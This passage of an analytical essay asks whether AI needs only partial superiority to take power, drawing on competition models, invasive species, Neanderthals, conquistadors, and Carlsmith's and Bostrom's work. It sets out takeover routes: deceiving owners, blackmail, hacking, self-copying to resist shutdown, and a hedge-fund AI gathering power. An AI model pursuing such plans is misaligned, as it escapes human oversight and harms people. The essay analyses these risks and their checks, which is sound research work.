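| Newcomers' capacity | Each newcomer counts as | Each resident counts as | Outcome |
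|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 1 resident | 0.9 newcomers | Residents die out |
| 120 | 0.6 residents | 0.9 newcomers | Both survive, at about 61 and 65 |
| 170 | 0.6 residents | 0.9 newcomers | Residents die out |
| 120 | 1 resident | 1.3 newcomers | Whichever species is established first keeps the other out |

Residents have a capacity of 100 in every row. The third row shows that a large enough advantage can make up for a smaller overlap in needs. In the last row, residents interfere so much with newcomers that the stronger species cannot establish itself if it arrives in small numbers. Being there first can therefore protect a weaker party, but only until something else reduces its numbers.

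Moravec's rule is the special case in which the two species need exactly the same things. Both a and b are then 1, and a newcomer with a capacity of 101 will eventually replace a resident with a capacity of 100. Ecologists call this the competitive exclusion principle. Moravec's argument about prices resembles a related rule from the ecologist David Tilman: when species depend on a single scarce resource, the one that can live on the least of it displaces the others. But if there are two scarce resources, both species can survive under Tilman's rule as long as each is better at living on a different one. The resident might therefore survive a newcomer that is superior in only some respects.

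However, a species can survive without keeping its position. In the example where the species coexist, the residents still lose 39 per cent of their numbers. The model also counts only individuals, so it doesn't measure power.

### How often introduced species cause extinctions

Species that people have moved around the world give a rough idea of how often a newcomer does serious damage. IPBES, an intergovernmental body on biodiversity, reviewed the evidence in *Summary for policymakers of the thematic assessment of invasive alien species* (Roy, Pauchard and colleagues, 2023). People have introduced more than 37,000 species that now maintain themselves in a new region. Researchers have documented harm from more than 3,500 of these, or about one in ten. The share varies from 6 per cent for plants to 22 per cent for invertebrates. At least 218 introduced species, about six in every thousand,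 have wiped out a native species locally.

So most newcomers that become established are not known to displace other species. The true share that cause harm is probably higher than recorded, since many introduced species have received little study and some begin to spread only long after they arrive. But the 37,000 exclude species that arrived and failed to establish themselves, and counting those would lower the share. More importantly, the figures cover both strong and weak newcomers, so they describe the typical case, and an AI that outperformed people at research and strategy would not be typical.

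The rare introduced species that are harmful do a great deal of harm. They contributed to 60 per cent of recorded global extinctions and were the only known cause of 16 per cent. About 90 per cent of the extinctions in which they were a major cause happened on islands, where many native species live nowhere else and cannot retreat. Humans live on every continent but have no other planet to retreat to, so it is unclear whether they are more like island species or mainland ones.

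Many ecologists think that introduced predators have caused more extinctions than introduced competitors. Roy and colleagues attribute more harm overall to competition (24 per cent) than to predation (18 per cent), but most of that harm falls short of extinction. One of their clearest cases of a global extinction is the Guam flycatcher, which was eliminated by a predator, the brown tree snake. But black rats are the only documented cause of the extinction of two species of rice rat in the Galápagos. The rice rats probably lived in much the same way as the black rats, so competition may have played a part.

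The same newcomer can also have very different effects in different places. In the Black Sea, the sea walnut, a kind of comb jelly, ate so much zooplankton that it contributed to the collapse of the anchovies, which feed on zooplankton too. It also lives in the Mediterranean, the Baltic and the North Sea, where no such collapse has followed. Roy and colleagues say that scientists do not yet understand well why the worst invasions are so bad.

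### Did modern humans outcompete the Neanderthals?

The disappearance of the Neanderthals about 40,000 years ago is probably the closest precedent for competition between humans and AI. Neanderthals and modern humans were both intelligent, used tools and learned from others of their kind. In *Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion*, Banks, d'Errico and colleagues (2008) combined archaeological sites and dates with simulations of the ancient climate. They found that the two groups had exploited similar niches, and they attribute the extinction to competition. In the model, a and b would have been close to 1, so even a small advantage could have been decisive.

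Gilpin, Feldman and Aoki added culture to the two-species model in 2016. In their model, population and culture affect each other, and a cultural advantage can let a small group of incoming modern humans replace a larger population of Neanderthals. The advantage need not come from better brains. This fits the cultural account of human success and shows how a newcomer that starts out weak could win later. In the example above, newcomers who each count as 0.6 of a resident coexist with the residents while the land can support 120 newcomers. If their knowledge grows until the same land can support 170 of them, the residents die out.

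But modern humans may not have needed an advantage. Kolodny and Feldman (2017), in *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration and random species drift*, modelled two populations of equal ability. In a simplified version of the model, a hundred territories are each held by one band, and whenever a band dies out, a randomly chosen neighbouring band takes over its land. If modern humans begin with ten of the territories, they have a 10 per cent chance of eventually holding them all. The odds change if new bands of modern humans keep arriving from Africa while no new Neanderthals arrive. Modern humans can then return after losing every territory, but Neanderthals cannot, so given enough time modern humans are certain to replace them.

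Kolodny and Feldman offer this as a null hypothesis, which others must rule out before claiming that superiority was the cause. They could not reject it under a wide range of assumptions. The replacement itself is therefore not evidence that modern humans had an advantage. They may still have had one, and Feldman worked on both models.

*Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity might be sufficient to account for Neanderthal extinction* (Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues, 2019) goes further and leaves out competition altogether. Neanderthals were already few when modern humans arrived. Small populations suffer from inbreeding, bad luck and Allee effects, which are problems caused by low numbers, such as difficulty finding a mate. In these models, that might have been enough to wipe out the Neanderthals even if they had been identical to modern humans in intelligence and culture. *A simple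 analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* describes another possibility, in which small groups of modern humans kept joining Neanderthal communities and having children there until little of the Neanderthal population remained distinct.

These are all models of what could have happened, and the evidence doesn't clearly favour one of them. Modern humans did replace the Neanderthals, which is some reason to worry about a second intelligent species. But the case doesn't prove that the cleverer party wins, because it is disputed whether modern humans won out by being cleverer.

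### How far the comparison applies to AI

People and AI systems need some of the same things. Data centres use land and electricity that homes, farms and factories could use instead. But software doesn't need food or clean air, so its needs overlap with ours less than the needs of two similar animals overlap. This is reassuring only if the difference in strength is moderate. In the model, even if each newcomer limits the residents only a tenth as much as another resident would, the residents die out once the newcomers' capacity exceeds 1,000. An AI economy that kept expanding could therefore crowd people out even if it had no use for food or clean air.

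The overlap is greater for influence. Two parties with incompatible wishes cannot both decide what an army does or what a law says. They can compromise or take turns, as human rivals often do, but when one side gains control over such a decision, the other loses some. If AI systems and people came to want different things, Moravec's rule would come closest to being true for influence.

However, animals compete because natural selection favours those that leave more offspring, and this need not be true of machines that people design. Moravec (1993), in *The Age of Robots*, wrote that early robots could "act on our behalf as literal-minded slaves". A program has no drive to copy itself merely because it exists. Still, design is less of a safeguard than it seems, because the pressure to expand could come from the market. Moravec's argument about prices requires only that companies compete and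 that those using more machines do better. People also introduced many of the world's invasive species on purpose, for their expected benefits, without knowing or considering what harm they would do.

Moravec acknowledges another difference between humans and marsupials, which is that humans have governments that can tax their competitors. He thinks taxes on robot industries could support humans "in high style", perhaps for a long time. This would protect people only as long as they controlled the government that collected the taxes.

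AI is a more dangerous newcomer in one way, because a company can start thousands of copies of a system at once. Many introduced animals fail because only a few arrive, and they have trouble finding mates and surviving a bad year. But identical copies also share the same flaws, so a single weakness could disable all of them, as a disease can sweep through an inbred population. The steady supply of new AI systems resembles the migration in Kolodny and Feldman's model, in which modern humans eventually replaced Neanderthals without being superior to them. But Neanderthals couldn't stop people from leaving Africa, whereas people run the companies that supply AI systems, and governments can regulate those companies.

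The competition model assumes that each side only hinders the other, so a and b are positive. When two species help each other, the numbers are negative. If each newcomer counted as minus 0.2 of a resident, 50 newcomers would raise the number of residents the environment could support from 100 to 110. People and AI arguably help each other now, because people gain from using AI, and AI needs people to make its chips, supply its electricity and repair its buildings. An AI that could maintain itself would no longer need people, and b would then rise to zero or above, even if people still found the AI useful. People would then have more to lose than the AI if the two stopped cooperating.

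## Have human groups won power over others with an advantage in only a few areas?

The ecological model leaves out alliances, threats and broken promises, which often decide contests between human groups and can let a small force beat a much larger one. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) bases an argument about AI on three examples from the early sixteenth century. Hernán Cortés overthrew the Aztec Empire, Francisco Pizarro took over the Inca Empire, and Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean. Kokotajlo argues that all three began with a tiny share of their opponents' resources, knew little about the places they invaded and quarrelled with their own side, and that their technology and cunning were "better but not that much better".

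Kokotajlo is replying to what he calls the China Argument, which holds that an AI would need to be stronger than everyone else combined, because China is far more capable than any single person but cannot take over the world. When he later reviewed his essay, he called this an important point of disagreement. He noted that Carlsmith's report gives AI only a 40 per cent chance of taking over even if it escapes, seeks power and does at least a trillion dollars of damage. If small forces can conquer large societies, that figure may be too low.

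### Cortés in Mexico

Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 men and marched inland with fifteen horses. Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, had about a quarter of a million people (Camilla Townsend, *Burying the White Gods*, 2003). The Spaniards were worse than the locals at much of what mattered there. They had one translator, relied on the city for food, and could fire a gun only a sixth as often as an archer could shoot. In 1520 the residents rose against them and drove them out, killing between 400 and 600 Spaniards and at least a thousand of their native allies. About 440 Spaniards survived, with twelve crossbows and no guns, according to Brian Geeslin's popular account of the war.

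But Townsend argues that the Spaniards were nearly unbeatable on open ground. Metal armour stopped most arrows, Spanish guns and crossbows pierced cotton armour, and a few mounted lancers could scatter a crowd. On the lake around the city, Spanish sailing boats sank large numbers of canoes.

Townsend considers the ocean-going ships more important than any of these weapons. Seven arrived with men and supplies in mid-1520, and three more followed in early 1521. By April 1521, Cortés had 18 cannon and about 900 soldiers, 86 of them horsemen. If Geeslin's figure is right, about half of those soldiers had joined him since the retreat. Cortés did not conquer the empire with only the 500 men he started with, though Kokotajlo is right that Spain never committed anything close to its full strength.

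The Spaniards also relied on local allies for most of the fighting. Spaniards made up less than 1 per cent of the army that besieged Tenochtitlan, according to the historian Matthew Restall's essay for Oxford University Press, *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán* (2021). Their most important allies came from Tlaxcala, a state that had resisted the Aztecs for decades. The Tlaxcalans provided tens of thousands of warriors, as well as food, shelter and knowledge of the land.

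The Tlaxcalans had their own aims in allying with Spain. The archaeologist David Carballo explains in *Native conquistadors* (2021) that Mexican states usually taxed the cities they defeated and let them run their own affairs. Spain was beginning to impose direct rule, so the two sides expected different things from the alliance. Tlaxcala pressed for special status and remained partly self-governing for the rest of the century, but Spain became the dominant power in the region.

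A small party can decide a war without being strong enough to rule afterwards. Suppose two rivals have 100,000 and 95,000 equally good soldiers. A newcomer with a force as strong as 10,000 of those soldiers can make the weaker side win, but it supplies less than a tenth of the winning army's strength, and its allies could then turn on it. Restall describes something similar in Mexico. When Tenochtitlan fell in August 1521, about a thousand Spaniards were present, and two native states, Tlaxcala and Tetzcoco, were well placed to take over. He dates the conquest from 1517 to 1547. During that time more Spaniards arrived, epidemics killed many of their former allies and enemies, and the Spaniards governed largely through local nobles.

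### Pizarro and Albuquerque

Kokotajlo's figures for the other two cases come from Wikipedia. Pizarro arrived in Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers. The Inca Empire was larger than the Aztec one, but an epidemic and a civil war had weakened it. The emperor, Atahualpa, had just defeated his brother and agreed to a meeting because Pizarro claimed to come in peace. Pizarro's men killed the emperor's attendants and took Atahualpa hostage.

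For months Pizarro gave orders through the captive emperor. He then killed the emperor, allied with some of the Inca generals and took the capital, Cuzco. One of his puppet rulers, Manco Inca, later rebelled and destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake the city. The Spaniards also fought a civil war among themselves, and their control was not complete until 1572, forty years after they had captured the emperor in a single day.

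Albuquerque usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, and his opponents sometimes had more cannon than he did. His advantages were better ships and Portugal's long experience seizing ports and building forts along the African coast. Like Cortés and Pizarro, he relied on local allies.

Kokotajlo overstates Albuquerque's success when he says that by 1513 Albuquerque had carried out his plan to seize the region's strategic ports. Albuquerque failed to take Aden, near the entrance to the Red Sea, that year and did not secure Hormuz, at the entrance to the Persian Gulf, until 1515. He also never tried to govern the large states inland. But holding ports gave the Portuguese power over trade, and many merchants had to buy passes from them to sail safely.

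### Disease, and the size of the Spanish advantage

Several readers objected that disease did more than technology or cunning to defeat the American empires. One of them, Matthew Barnett, argued that smallpox wrecked the Aztec chain of command. In Peru it killed the emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived, which set off the civil war. Barnett also pointed out that Europeans conquered little of Africa until the late nineteenth century and that Africans already had immunity to Old World diseases.

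Kokotajlo replied that disease had not helped Albuquerque. He also argued that even a 90 per cent fall in native strength would not change his conclusion much, because a small force that could have beaten a society 10,000 times its size would still be facing one 1,000 times its size. Barnett answered that power does not fall in proportion to population, because a society that loses nine people in ten may no longer be able to organise anything. Kokotajlo thought the early death toll was closer to half, and predicted that the Black Death had not let bands of adventurers take over European kingdoms. He added a caveat that his lesson applied "in times of chaos & disruption", but withdrew the caveat after reading three history books.

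The timing of the epidemics doesn't settle the argument. Kokotajlo points out that Cortés had entered Tenochtitlan, taken its ruler, Moctezuma, hostage and allied with Tlaxcala before smallpox reached the city. But by then the Aztecs had driven him out. He won only after smallpox, new ships and more allies had arrived, so nobody can tell whether he would have won without the disease. Smallpox also struck the Spaniards' allies, as Townsend notes, so it may have done little to change the balance between the two armies. In Peru the epidemic came before the conquest. Of the three conquests, only Albuquerque's is clearly free of this problem, and he took ports rather than an empire.

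If Barnett is right, the conquerors still had an advantage in one area, which was immunity. AI systems cannot catch human diseases, so a pandemic would weaken people without directly harming the AI. Barnett thought the possibility of an AI creating a pandemic deserved study as a separate risk.

Historians also disagree about how small the Spanish advantage was. Kokotajlo said in a 2020 talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, that many Spaniards swapped their metal armour for Aztec cotton armour because it was almost as good. But Townsend sees "a huge divide" between the two sides' military capabilities. In his essay, Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training could have conquered Mexico, and infers that the Spaniards must have had better strategy and diplomacy. Those warriors would also have lacked ships bringing more men, horses and powder,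 however, so the thought experiment does not isolate the effect of strategy and diplomacy.

Mexico is therefore stronger evidence that a narrow advantage can be enough to win power than that a small one can. The Spaniards were worse than the locals at many things but may have been far better at a few that decided battles.

### Is exploiting division a key task?

In his talk, Kokotajlo describes military takeover as "a diplomatic process" of persuading people to obey. Each victory brings allies for the next battle, so the conqueror never has to defeat everyone at once. If he is right, exploiting divisions among opponents looks like a good candidate for a key task.

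But it is unclear who was exploiting whom in Mexico. Restall argues that native leaders had been waiting for a chance to rise against Moctezuma and that Cortés skilfully used alliances with them, according to a Kirkus review of one of his books. He also shows that Cortés's captains did not control the final campaign, according to a review in Not Even Past. On this account, the Tlaxcalans were exploiting a division between the Aztecs and the Spaniards, but misjudged what would happen after the victory.

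The Aztecs tried the same tactic. They rebelled after a second Spanish army landed to arrest Cortés, which showed them that the Spaniards were divided. Moctezuma also offered a year's tax relief to towns that refused to join the Spaniards. Townsend argues that this was a weak offer compared with the threat of horsemen burning a town. Cortés had burned more than ten villages in Tlaxcala before its leaders made peace. Many allies left after a serious Spanish defeat in 1521, and Townsend links their return to the arrival of another supply ship.

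So to exploit division, a party must also be able to offer a benefit that a faction wants or make a threat that it fears. At Plassey in Bengal in 1757, Robert Clive beat an army many times larger than his own, largely because one of its commanders, Mir Jafar, had agreed to hold back his troops in return for becoming ruler. Clive's skill as a negotiator would have achieved little if the East India Company had not been strong enough to make that promise believable. It seems best to treat exploiting division as a part of strategy and persuasion that multiplies a party's other strengths.

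A company or government that was losing to a competitor might accept help with research, hacking or military planning from an AI it did not fully trust. Kokotajlo imagines people with AI advisers defeating people without them, after which the advisers gradually become the real rulers. The advisers would not need a robot army, because the humans who obeyed them would put down those who did not. Tlaxcala's experience suggests that the winning faction might not notice its loss of power until after the war.

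People could also try to exploit divisions among AI systems, but this might fail because rivals sometimes cooperate against a third party. In 1900, for example, several competing empires sent a joint force to suppress the Boxer Rebellion in China.

One participant in the discussion of Kokotajlo's talk compares conquest to an epidemic. If each conquered region adds more strength than is needed to hold it, the conqueror can keep growing until nothing is left to conquer. Another participant suggests that large premodern empires tended to stop growing at around 60 million people, and that the Mongol Empire reached about 110 million and then split in a war of succession. Slow communication and disputes over succession would probably be smaller obstacles for AI systems that can send messages instantly and do not die of old age.

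### When an advantage was not enough

Kokotajlo denies choosing his cases because they succeeded. He began with Cortés and Pizarro, predicted similar stories from the same period, and then found Albuquerque. When someone at the talk asked about failed conquistadors, he mentioned perhaps a dozen groups that had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. He added that there were no other major empires there to conquer.

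This leaves out places where people fought the Spaniards off. An essay in The New York Review of Books describes how Paquiquineo, a Native American convert to Catholicism, led a rebellion that killed all but one of the Europeans at a mission on the east coast of what is now the United States. Philip II of Spain then cancelled further exploration of that coast. In Chile, the Mapuche killed the Spanish governor, Pedro de Valdivia, in 1553. Their leader, Lautaro, had been Valdivia's servant and knew how the Spaniards used horses. The Mapuche soon became skilled riders and kept much of their land until the nineteenth century.

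Both rebel leaders had lived among the Spaniards, so they knew their enemy. The Mapuche also had no emperor for the Spaniards to capture. The Aztecs and Incas may have been easier to conquer partly because they were centralised, with a system of taxes and officials that a newcomer could take over. Modern states are even more centralised, although most have laws for replacing a captured leader.

For centuries, Europeans in tropical Africa held little more than coastal forts. In the interior, malaria killed large numbers of them until quinine came into wide use in the nineteenth century, and sleeping sickness killed their horses. Kokotajlo argues that this supports his view, because disease rather than African armies may have stopped them. But it counts against the idea that superiority at the key tasks is always enough, because Europeans had better ships and guns and a weakness unrelated to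 fighting still kept them out.

Wealthy modern armies have also lost to much weaker opponents. The United States had far more firepower than its enemies in Vietnam, but the government it supported fell in 1975. The United States later spent twenty years fighting in Afghanistan, where the Taliban retook Kabul in August 2021 as American forces were leaving. American troops could win most battles, but they could not build a government that enough people would defend without them. The insurgents only had to last until the Americans decided the war was no longer worth fighting.

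In these cases, an advantage in weapons and strategy brought lasting power in some places and not in others. It worked best where the invaders found allies, could replace their losses and wanted to stay. The cases don't provide a success rate, since nobody has a complete list of attempted conquests.

### Would people regain power later?

AI Impacts gives a more hopeful reading of colonial history in its list of objections to the second species argument. Stronger countries today arguably control weaker ones but do not wipe them out, and most colonised countries eventually became independent.

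The point about extermination is mostly correct, but people can lose power without being wiped out. A comment on Dung's essay argues that the standard social-science models of war rarely predict war as the default, even between parties with unequal power and conflicting aims, which is a reason to expect deals rather than constant fighting. But a weaker party can also lose its influence through a deal, and the Spaniards later broke the treaties they had signed with their native allies.

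Independence is better evidence, but it came late and often gave power to people other than those who had been conquered. Spain ruled Mexico for three centuries. When Mexico became independent in 1821, most of its new leaders were of Spanish descent, and the Aztec state did not return. Independence also left settlers in charge in the United States and Australia. In India and most of Africa, where settlers were a small minority, the colonised population took over the government. A count of independent countries therefore includes both places where the colonised population regained power and places where it lost power permanently.

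Colonised people regained power partly because they and their rulers were both human. Independence movements could appeal to rulers' consciences and to ideals they claimed to believe in, such as liberty and self-government, and some voters in the ruling countries came to agree with the movements. Such appeals might also work on AI, since developers train AI systems on human writing and try to give them human values. But the second species argument assumes that developers have failed to give AI those values, and a misaligned AI might understand an appeal to justice without caring about it.

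Colonial rule was also hard to sustain, which helped end it. Colonial governments needed local workers, soldiers and officials, so strikes and mutinies could hurt them. Britain and France were short of money after the Second World War, and France spent heavily on failed attempts to hold Vietnam and Algeria by force. People would have similar leverage over an AI only until it could maintain itself. Unlike the American army in Afghanistan, an AI would also have no homeland to return to, and it might have no reason to give up.

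Finally, the rulers' technology spread to the people they ruled or threatened. Ethiopia defeated an Italian invasion at Adwa in 1896 with the help of modern rifles, many of them imported from Europe. Japan avoided colonisation partly by adopting Western weapons and industry within a few decades. People could likewise use many of the tools that an AI invented. But although the Mapuche could learn to ride horses, people could not learn to think as fast as the AI. To match it, they would have to rely on other AI systems that were on their side.

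## Which tasks give power, and is it enough to be best at some of them?

Cortés and Pizarro were worse than the people they conquered at most things, but their few advantages helped decide battles. Anyone who argues that AI could likewise defeat people with a few advantages has to say in advance which ones would be decisive, because some advantages, such as a calculator's superiority at arithmetic, give no power. AI Impacts objects to the second species argument because "cognitive abilities" is a very broad term, and it is unclear which of them a species must be best at to dominate.

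Fast calculation has sometimes mattered a great deal. During the Second World War, British codebreakers used the Colossus machines to help them read messages from the German high command, and people working by hand would have been far too slow. Colossus gave the British government power but gained none itself, because it had no aims and did only what its operators set it up to do.

A calculator therefore lacks power partly because of its task and partly because it makes no plans. Anyone can buy one, so being good at arithmetic no longer gives anyone an advantage. Where superhuman calculation does give an advantage, it goes to the machine's owner, unless the machine makes plans of its own.

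In *Superintelligence* (2016 edition), Bostrom lists the tasks that matter for gaining power and asks which of them a system can do. A single intelligence score wouldn't be enough to identify the abilities that matter. He says that if we learned a future AI will have an IQ of 6,455, we would have no idea what it could do, since it might be a bundle of programs that solve test questions and do little else.

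### Carlsmith's condition

In Carlsmith's report, an AI system has "advanced capabilities" if it outperforms the best humans at some of the tasks that give significant power in today's world. His examples include research, engineering, strategy, hacking and persuasion. The system can consist of many smaller ones working together, but they must be able to do nearly all of the work without people. A program that only finds security holes for human hackers to exploit would not qualify.

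Outperforming people at some tasks that give power is a lower bar than AGI or superintelligence. Carlsmith wants to identify systems whose attempts to gain power would be worth taking seriously, and he doesn't think they must be better than people at everything. He favours a more precise and more demanding threshold, at which machines can do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers. But he thinks the danger could arise before AI reaches it.

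Some systems that meet Carlsmith's low bar might not be threatening, even all together. He accepts this because he wants a condition that is necessary for danger, not one that is sufficient. He has yet to hear of a good threshold that is both, and doubts that one exists.

Carlsmith's condition may not be necessary, either. Kaj Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, points out that a person of ordinary intelligence who controls a nuclear power's arsenal could start a world war. A government that put a mediocre AI in charge of its missiles would create a similar danger. The condition makes most sense for systems that have to gain power themselves rather than being given it.

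Carlsmith also warns that which tasks give power can change dramatically as society and technology change. Skill at hacking was worthless before there were computers. Charming an absolute monarch could once bring influence that would now require winning over ministers, legislators and judges. Sotala makes the same point about biological weapons, since the skill an attacker needs depends on how good the world's defences are. AI could also change which tasks give power. If every bank could buy software that repaired its security holes, skill at hacking would bring less power than it does today.

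Carlsmith thinks a dangerous system would have more than advanced capabilities. It would also be an agent, and it would have "strategic awareness", meaning that its plans draw on a realistic picture of what it could do with power. Such a system could work out, about as well as people can, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. AlphaGo plans its moves but lacks this awareness because it models only the game of Go.

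### Bostrom's six superpowers

Bostrom's list resembles Carlsmith's, but he also explains how an AI trying to take control might use each ability.

| Superpower | Skills involved | What it could obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | AI programming, research on improving thinking | A more intelligent version of the system |
| Strategizing | Planning, forecasting, setting priorities | Distant goals, even against intelligent opponents |
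| Social manipulation | Modelling people, rhetoric, persuasion | Human helpers, release from confinement, changes in what states and organisations do |
| Hacking | Finding and exploiting security flaws | Computing power, money, escape, control of infrastructure and military robots |
| Technology research | Designing advanced technology, such as biotechnology | Weapons, surveillance, the means to settle space |
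| Economic productivity | Intellectual work that people will pay for | Money for influence, services and hardware |

Other writers have produced similar lists. *The AI risk repository* (2024), which collects risks described in earlier publications, includes hacking, persuasion, strategic planning and acquiring weapons. It adds deception and self-proliferation (a system's ability to spread copies of itself). The overlap between the lists is only modest evidence that they are right, because writers on this subject borrow from one another. What people have gained by being good at these things is better evidence.

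Skill at hacking has brought people money directly. In 2016, hackers used false payment orders to try to take nearly $1 billion from the Bangladesh central bank's account in New York. They got away with about $81 million, and banks blocked or recovered most of the rest.

Research has changed the balance of power between countries, but researchers have rarely gained much power from it. The physicists of the Manhattan Project knew more about building an atomic bomb than anyone else. In July 1945 Leo Szilard and dozens of his colleagues petitioned President Truman not to use it on Japan before publishing surrender terms and giving the country a chance to accept them. The United States dropped two bombs the following month. The government had the power because it owned the bombs. An AI that was brilliant at research would be in the same position as the physicists unless it could keep control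 of what it invented.

Persuasion is the hardest to judge, because nobody knows how much better than the best humans an AI could be at it. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 8*, one participant could not imagine what a superpower at social manipulation would look like, and thought the Soviet Union's efforts at it had achieved almost nothing. But an AI might not need to sway whole populations. *Online Influence Campaigns* (2025) repeats Sotala's argument that manipulating a few people could be catastrophic if they held powerful positions.

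Bostrom and Carlsmith differ most in how good a system has to be at these tasks. Carlsmith compares it with the best humans, while Bostrom compares it with the rest of civilisation combined. To have what Bostrom calls a hacking superpower, an AI would have to be better at hacking than every company, army and intelligence agency together, including any AI systems they used.

Running many copies would narrow this gap for some tasks. *Superintelligence 5*, an earlier post from the same reading group, describes Bostrom's idea of a collective superintelligence, a system of many smaller minds that is especially good at work that can be split into parts. Ten thousand copies of an expert hacker could search ten thousand programs for flaws at once. They would be much less useful in a negotiation with one president, where the quality of the argument matters more than the number of copies making it.

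Bostrom's standard is probably higher than it needs to be, because the rest of civilisation rarely combines against anyone. The Spaniards conquered Mexico without ever being stronger than all the local states together. Some people would probably oppose an AI, while others would do business with it and many would never notice it. If people did unite against it, the AI might need to come close to Bostrom's standard.

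Bostrom is unsure whether a system could have one superpower and lack the others for long. He can imagine an AI that excels only at engineering, but to invent things that work, it might also need to understand vague requests, predict how a design would behave in the real world, fix unexpected faults and obtain materials. He suspects that building a machine with any one superpower is as hard as building a general intelligence. If so, a system that was good enough at one of these tasks would probably be good at several, and a takeover by a very narrow system is unlikely.

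### How one strength could buy another

A system might also begin with one strength and use it to get others. Bostrom distinguishes a system's direct reach, what it can do now, from its indirect reach, everything it could do after building or acquiring new abilities. For example, money can pay for research, which can produce things to sell.

He adds, however, that if a system has no competitors, its starting abilities hardly matter once they pass some minimum, because it can take as long as it likes to develop the rest. If others have conflicting goals, its abilities relative to theirs do matter, because people could interrupt an AI while it was still using one strength to develop another.

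Bostrom describes a scenario from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in which an AI designs proteins that assemble themselves into tiny machines. The AI emails the DNA sequences to laboratories that make DNA to order, and finds someone it can pay, trick or blackmail into mixing the vials that arrive in the post. The tiny machines then build better ones. Bostrom notes that only the science would require more than human ability, since ordinary swindlers fool gullible people every day.

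The scenario shows how an AI might combine one superhuman skill with several ordinary ones, but it depends on Yudkowsky being right about the science. In 2020 the AI system AlphaFold 2 became very good at predicting the shapes of proteins, which scientists had been trying to do for decades. This helped biologists greatly, but it didn't enable anyone to make a self-building factory. Designing proteins that work together as a machine is a harder problem, and it may need far more trial and error than the scenario includes.

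Participants in the *Superintelligence 8* discussion consider a simpler example, an AI that trades better than anyone else. Suppose a hedge fund owns the AI, and the AI has a goal of its own that more power would help it achieve. To turn its trading skill into power, it would also need roughly an ordinary person's understanding of business and politics. A program that modelled only prices would keep making money for the fund forever, because its model would not include what money could buy outside the market.

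The AI's first task is to make a great deal of money. The Medallion Fund, run by the American firm Renaissance Technologies, reportedly earned an average of 66 per cent a year before fees from 1988 to 2018. At that rate, $10 million would become about $40 trillion in thirty years. The firm has kept the fund to roughly $10 billion because its methods work less well with larger sums. Big orders move prices against the buyer, and people who keep losing to the same trader eventually stop trading with it. A better trader would still hit these limits, only later. One participant thinks the AI would have to buy and run companies to get beyond billions.

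Others could also stop an AI trader by changing the rules. Another participant predicts that the world would close its stock markets for good rather than let one trader dominate them. That seems extreme, since companies and pension funds depend on those markets, but exchanges have milder options. In January 1980, after the Hunt brothers of Texas had bought up a large share of the world's available silver, the main New York exchange restricted further purchases. The price fell by more than three-quarters in about ten weeks, and the brothers could not pay what they owed. But the exchange knew that a few big buyers were behind the rise, and an AI that traded through hundreds of companies might be harder to spot.

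Next, the AI has to use the money to hire staff. The money legally belongs to the fund, so the AI must persuade the fund's owners to spend it, deceive them, or steal it. Each of these requires a skill other than trading. If it succeeds, it can hire lawyers, lobbyists and programmers, many of whom would be willing to work for an owner they had never met. But an employer that understands only trading cannot easily tell whether its programmers are any good, and any of the staff could become suspicious and call the police. Governments can also require companies to reveal who controls them.

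Then it needs computing power. Only a few companies make the most advanced AI chips, so refusing to sell them can be effective. The United States has restricted sales of such chips to China since 2022, and even wealthy Chinese companies have struggled to get as many as they want. Some have obtained smuggled chips or rented computers abroad, so the restrictions have slowed them but not stopped them.

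Finally, the trader could pay researchers to build a more general AI with the abilities it lacks. One participant describes this as an intelligence explosion that comes from hiring labour rather than from the AI's own work. Legislators could prevent it by banning or licensing such research. The trader also knows little about AI research, so it could not check whether the new system shared its goals, and it might end up paying for a rival.

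How likely the whole plan is to work depends on how its steps fit together. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the AI has a 70 per cent chance of success at each of the four:

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.24

A long plan can therefore fail even if each step is likely to succeed. But an AI might have several plans. Sotala, in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, emphasises that there are many ways for things to go wrong, any one of which could be enough. With three independent plans that each have a 24 per cent chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 56 per cent:

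1 − (1 − 0.24)³ ≈ 0.56

Real plans would not be independent, because people who discovered one would look for the others. The true figure would be lower than this formula gives. The calculation also assumes that at each step somebody wants to stop the AI. But its suppliers, its employees and the government that taxes it would all be making money from it, and most would see only their part of what it was doing.

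### Influence, resistance and control

The trader could gain power over some people long before it could rule everyone. "Partial superiority is enough" might mean enough to gain influence, to resist correction, or to control the whole world. These outcomes require very different abilities, and evidence that AI could achieve one doesn't show that it could achieve the others.

Influence requires only an ability that other people value and some freedom to decide how to use it. The trader would have influence as soon as it could direct some of the fund's money. But money does not protect its owner from a determined government. Mikhail Khodorkovsky was the richest man in Russia when the government arrested him in 2003, and he spent the next ten years in prison. An AI that had only influence would be easier to stop, because its owners could switch it off without a trial.

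To resist correction, an AI would have to make people unable or unwilling to switch it off or retrain it. It might copy itself to computers its developer doesn't control, become so important to hospitals and banks that nobody dares to remove it, or make threats. Some skill at hacking, deception and planning would help it more here than being the best in the world at trading.

A party can resist correction without being able to control anybody else. North Korea is poor and has few allies, but its government survives even though much richer countries want it gone, because its nuclear weapons make an invasion extremely dangerous. Sotala suggests that an AI that turned against its makers might similarly want only more autonomy and protection from other AIs. He uses the term "major strategic advantage" for a level of advantage "sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society", which an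 AI could have without being able to rule.

Controlling everyone requires what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete world domination. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that whether a technology gives this lead depends on what everyone else has, so one that would have been enough to take over the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The entry adds that domination may be much harder than destruction, because a ruler might have to be safe from every present and future attack.

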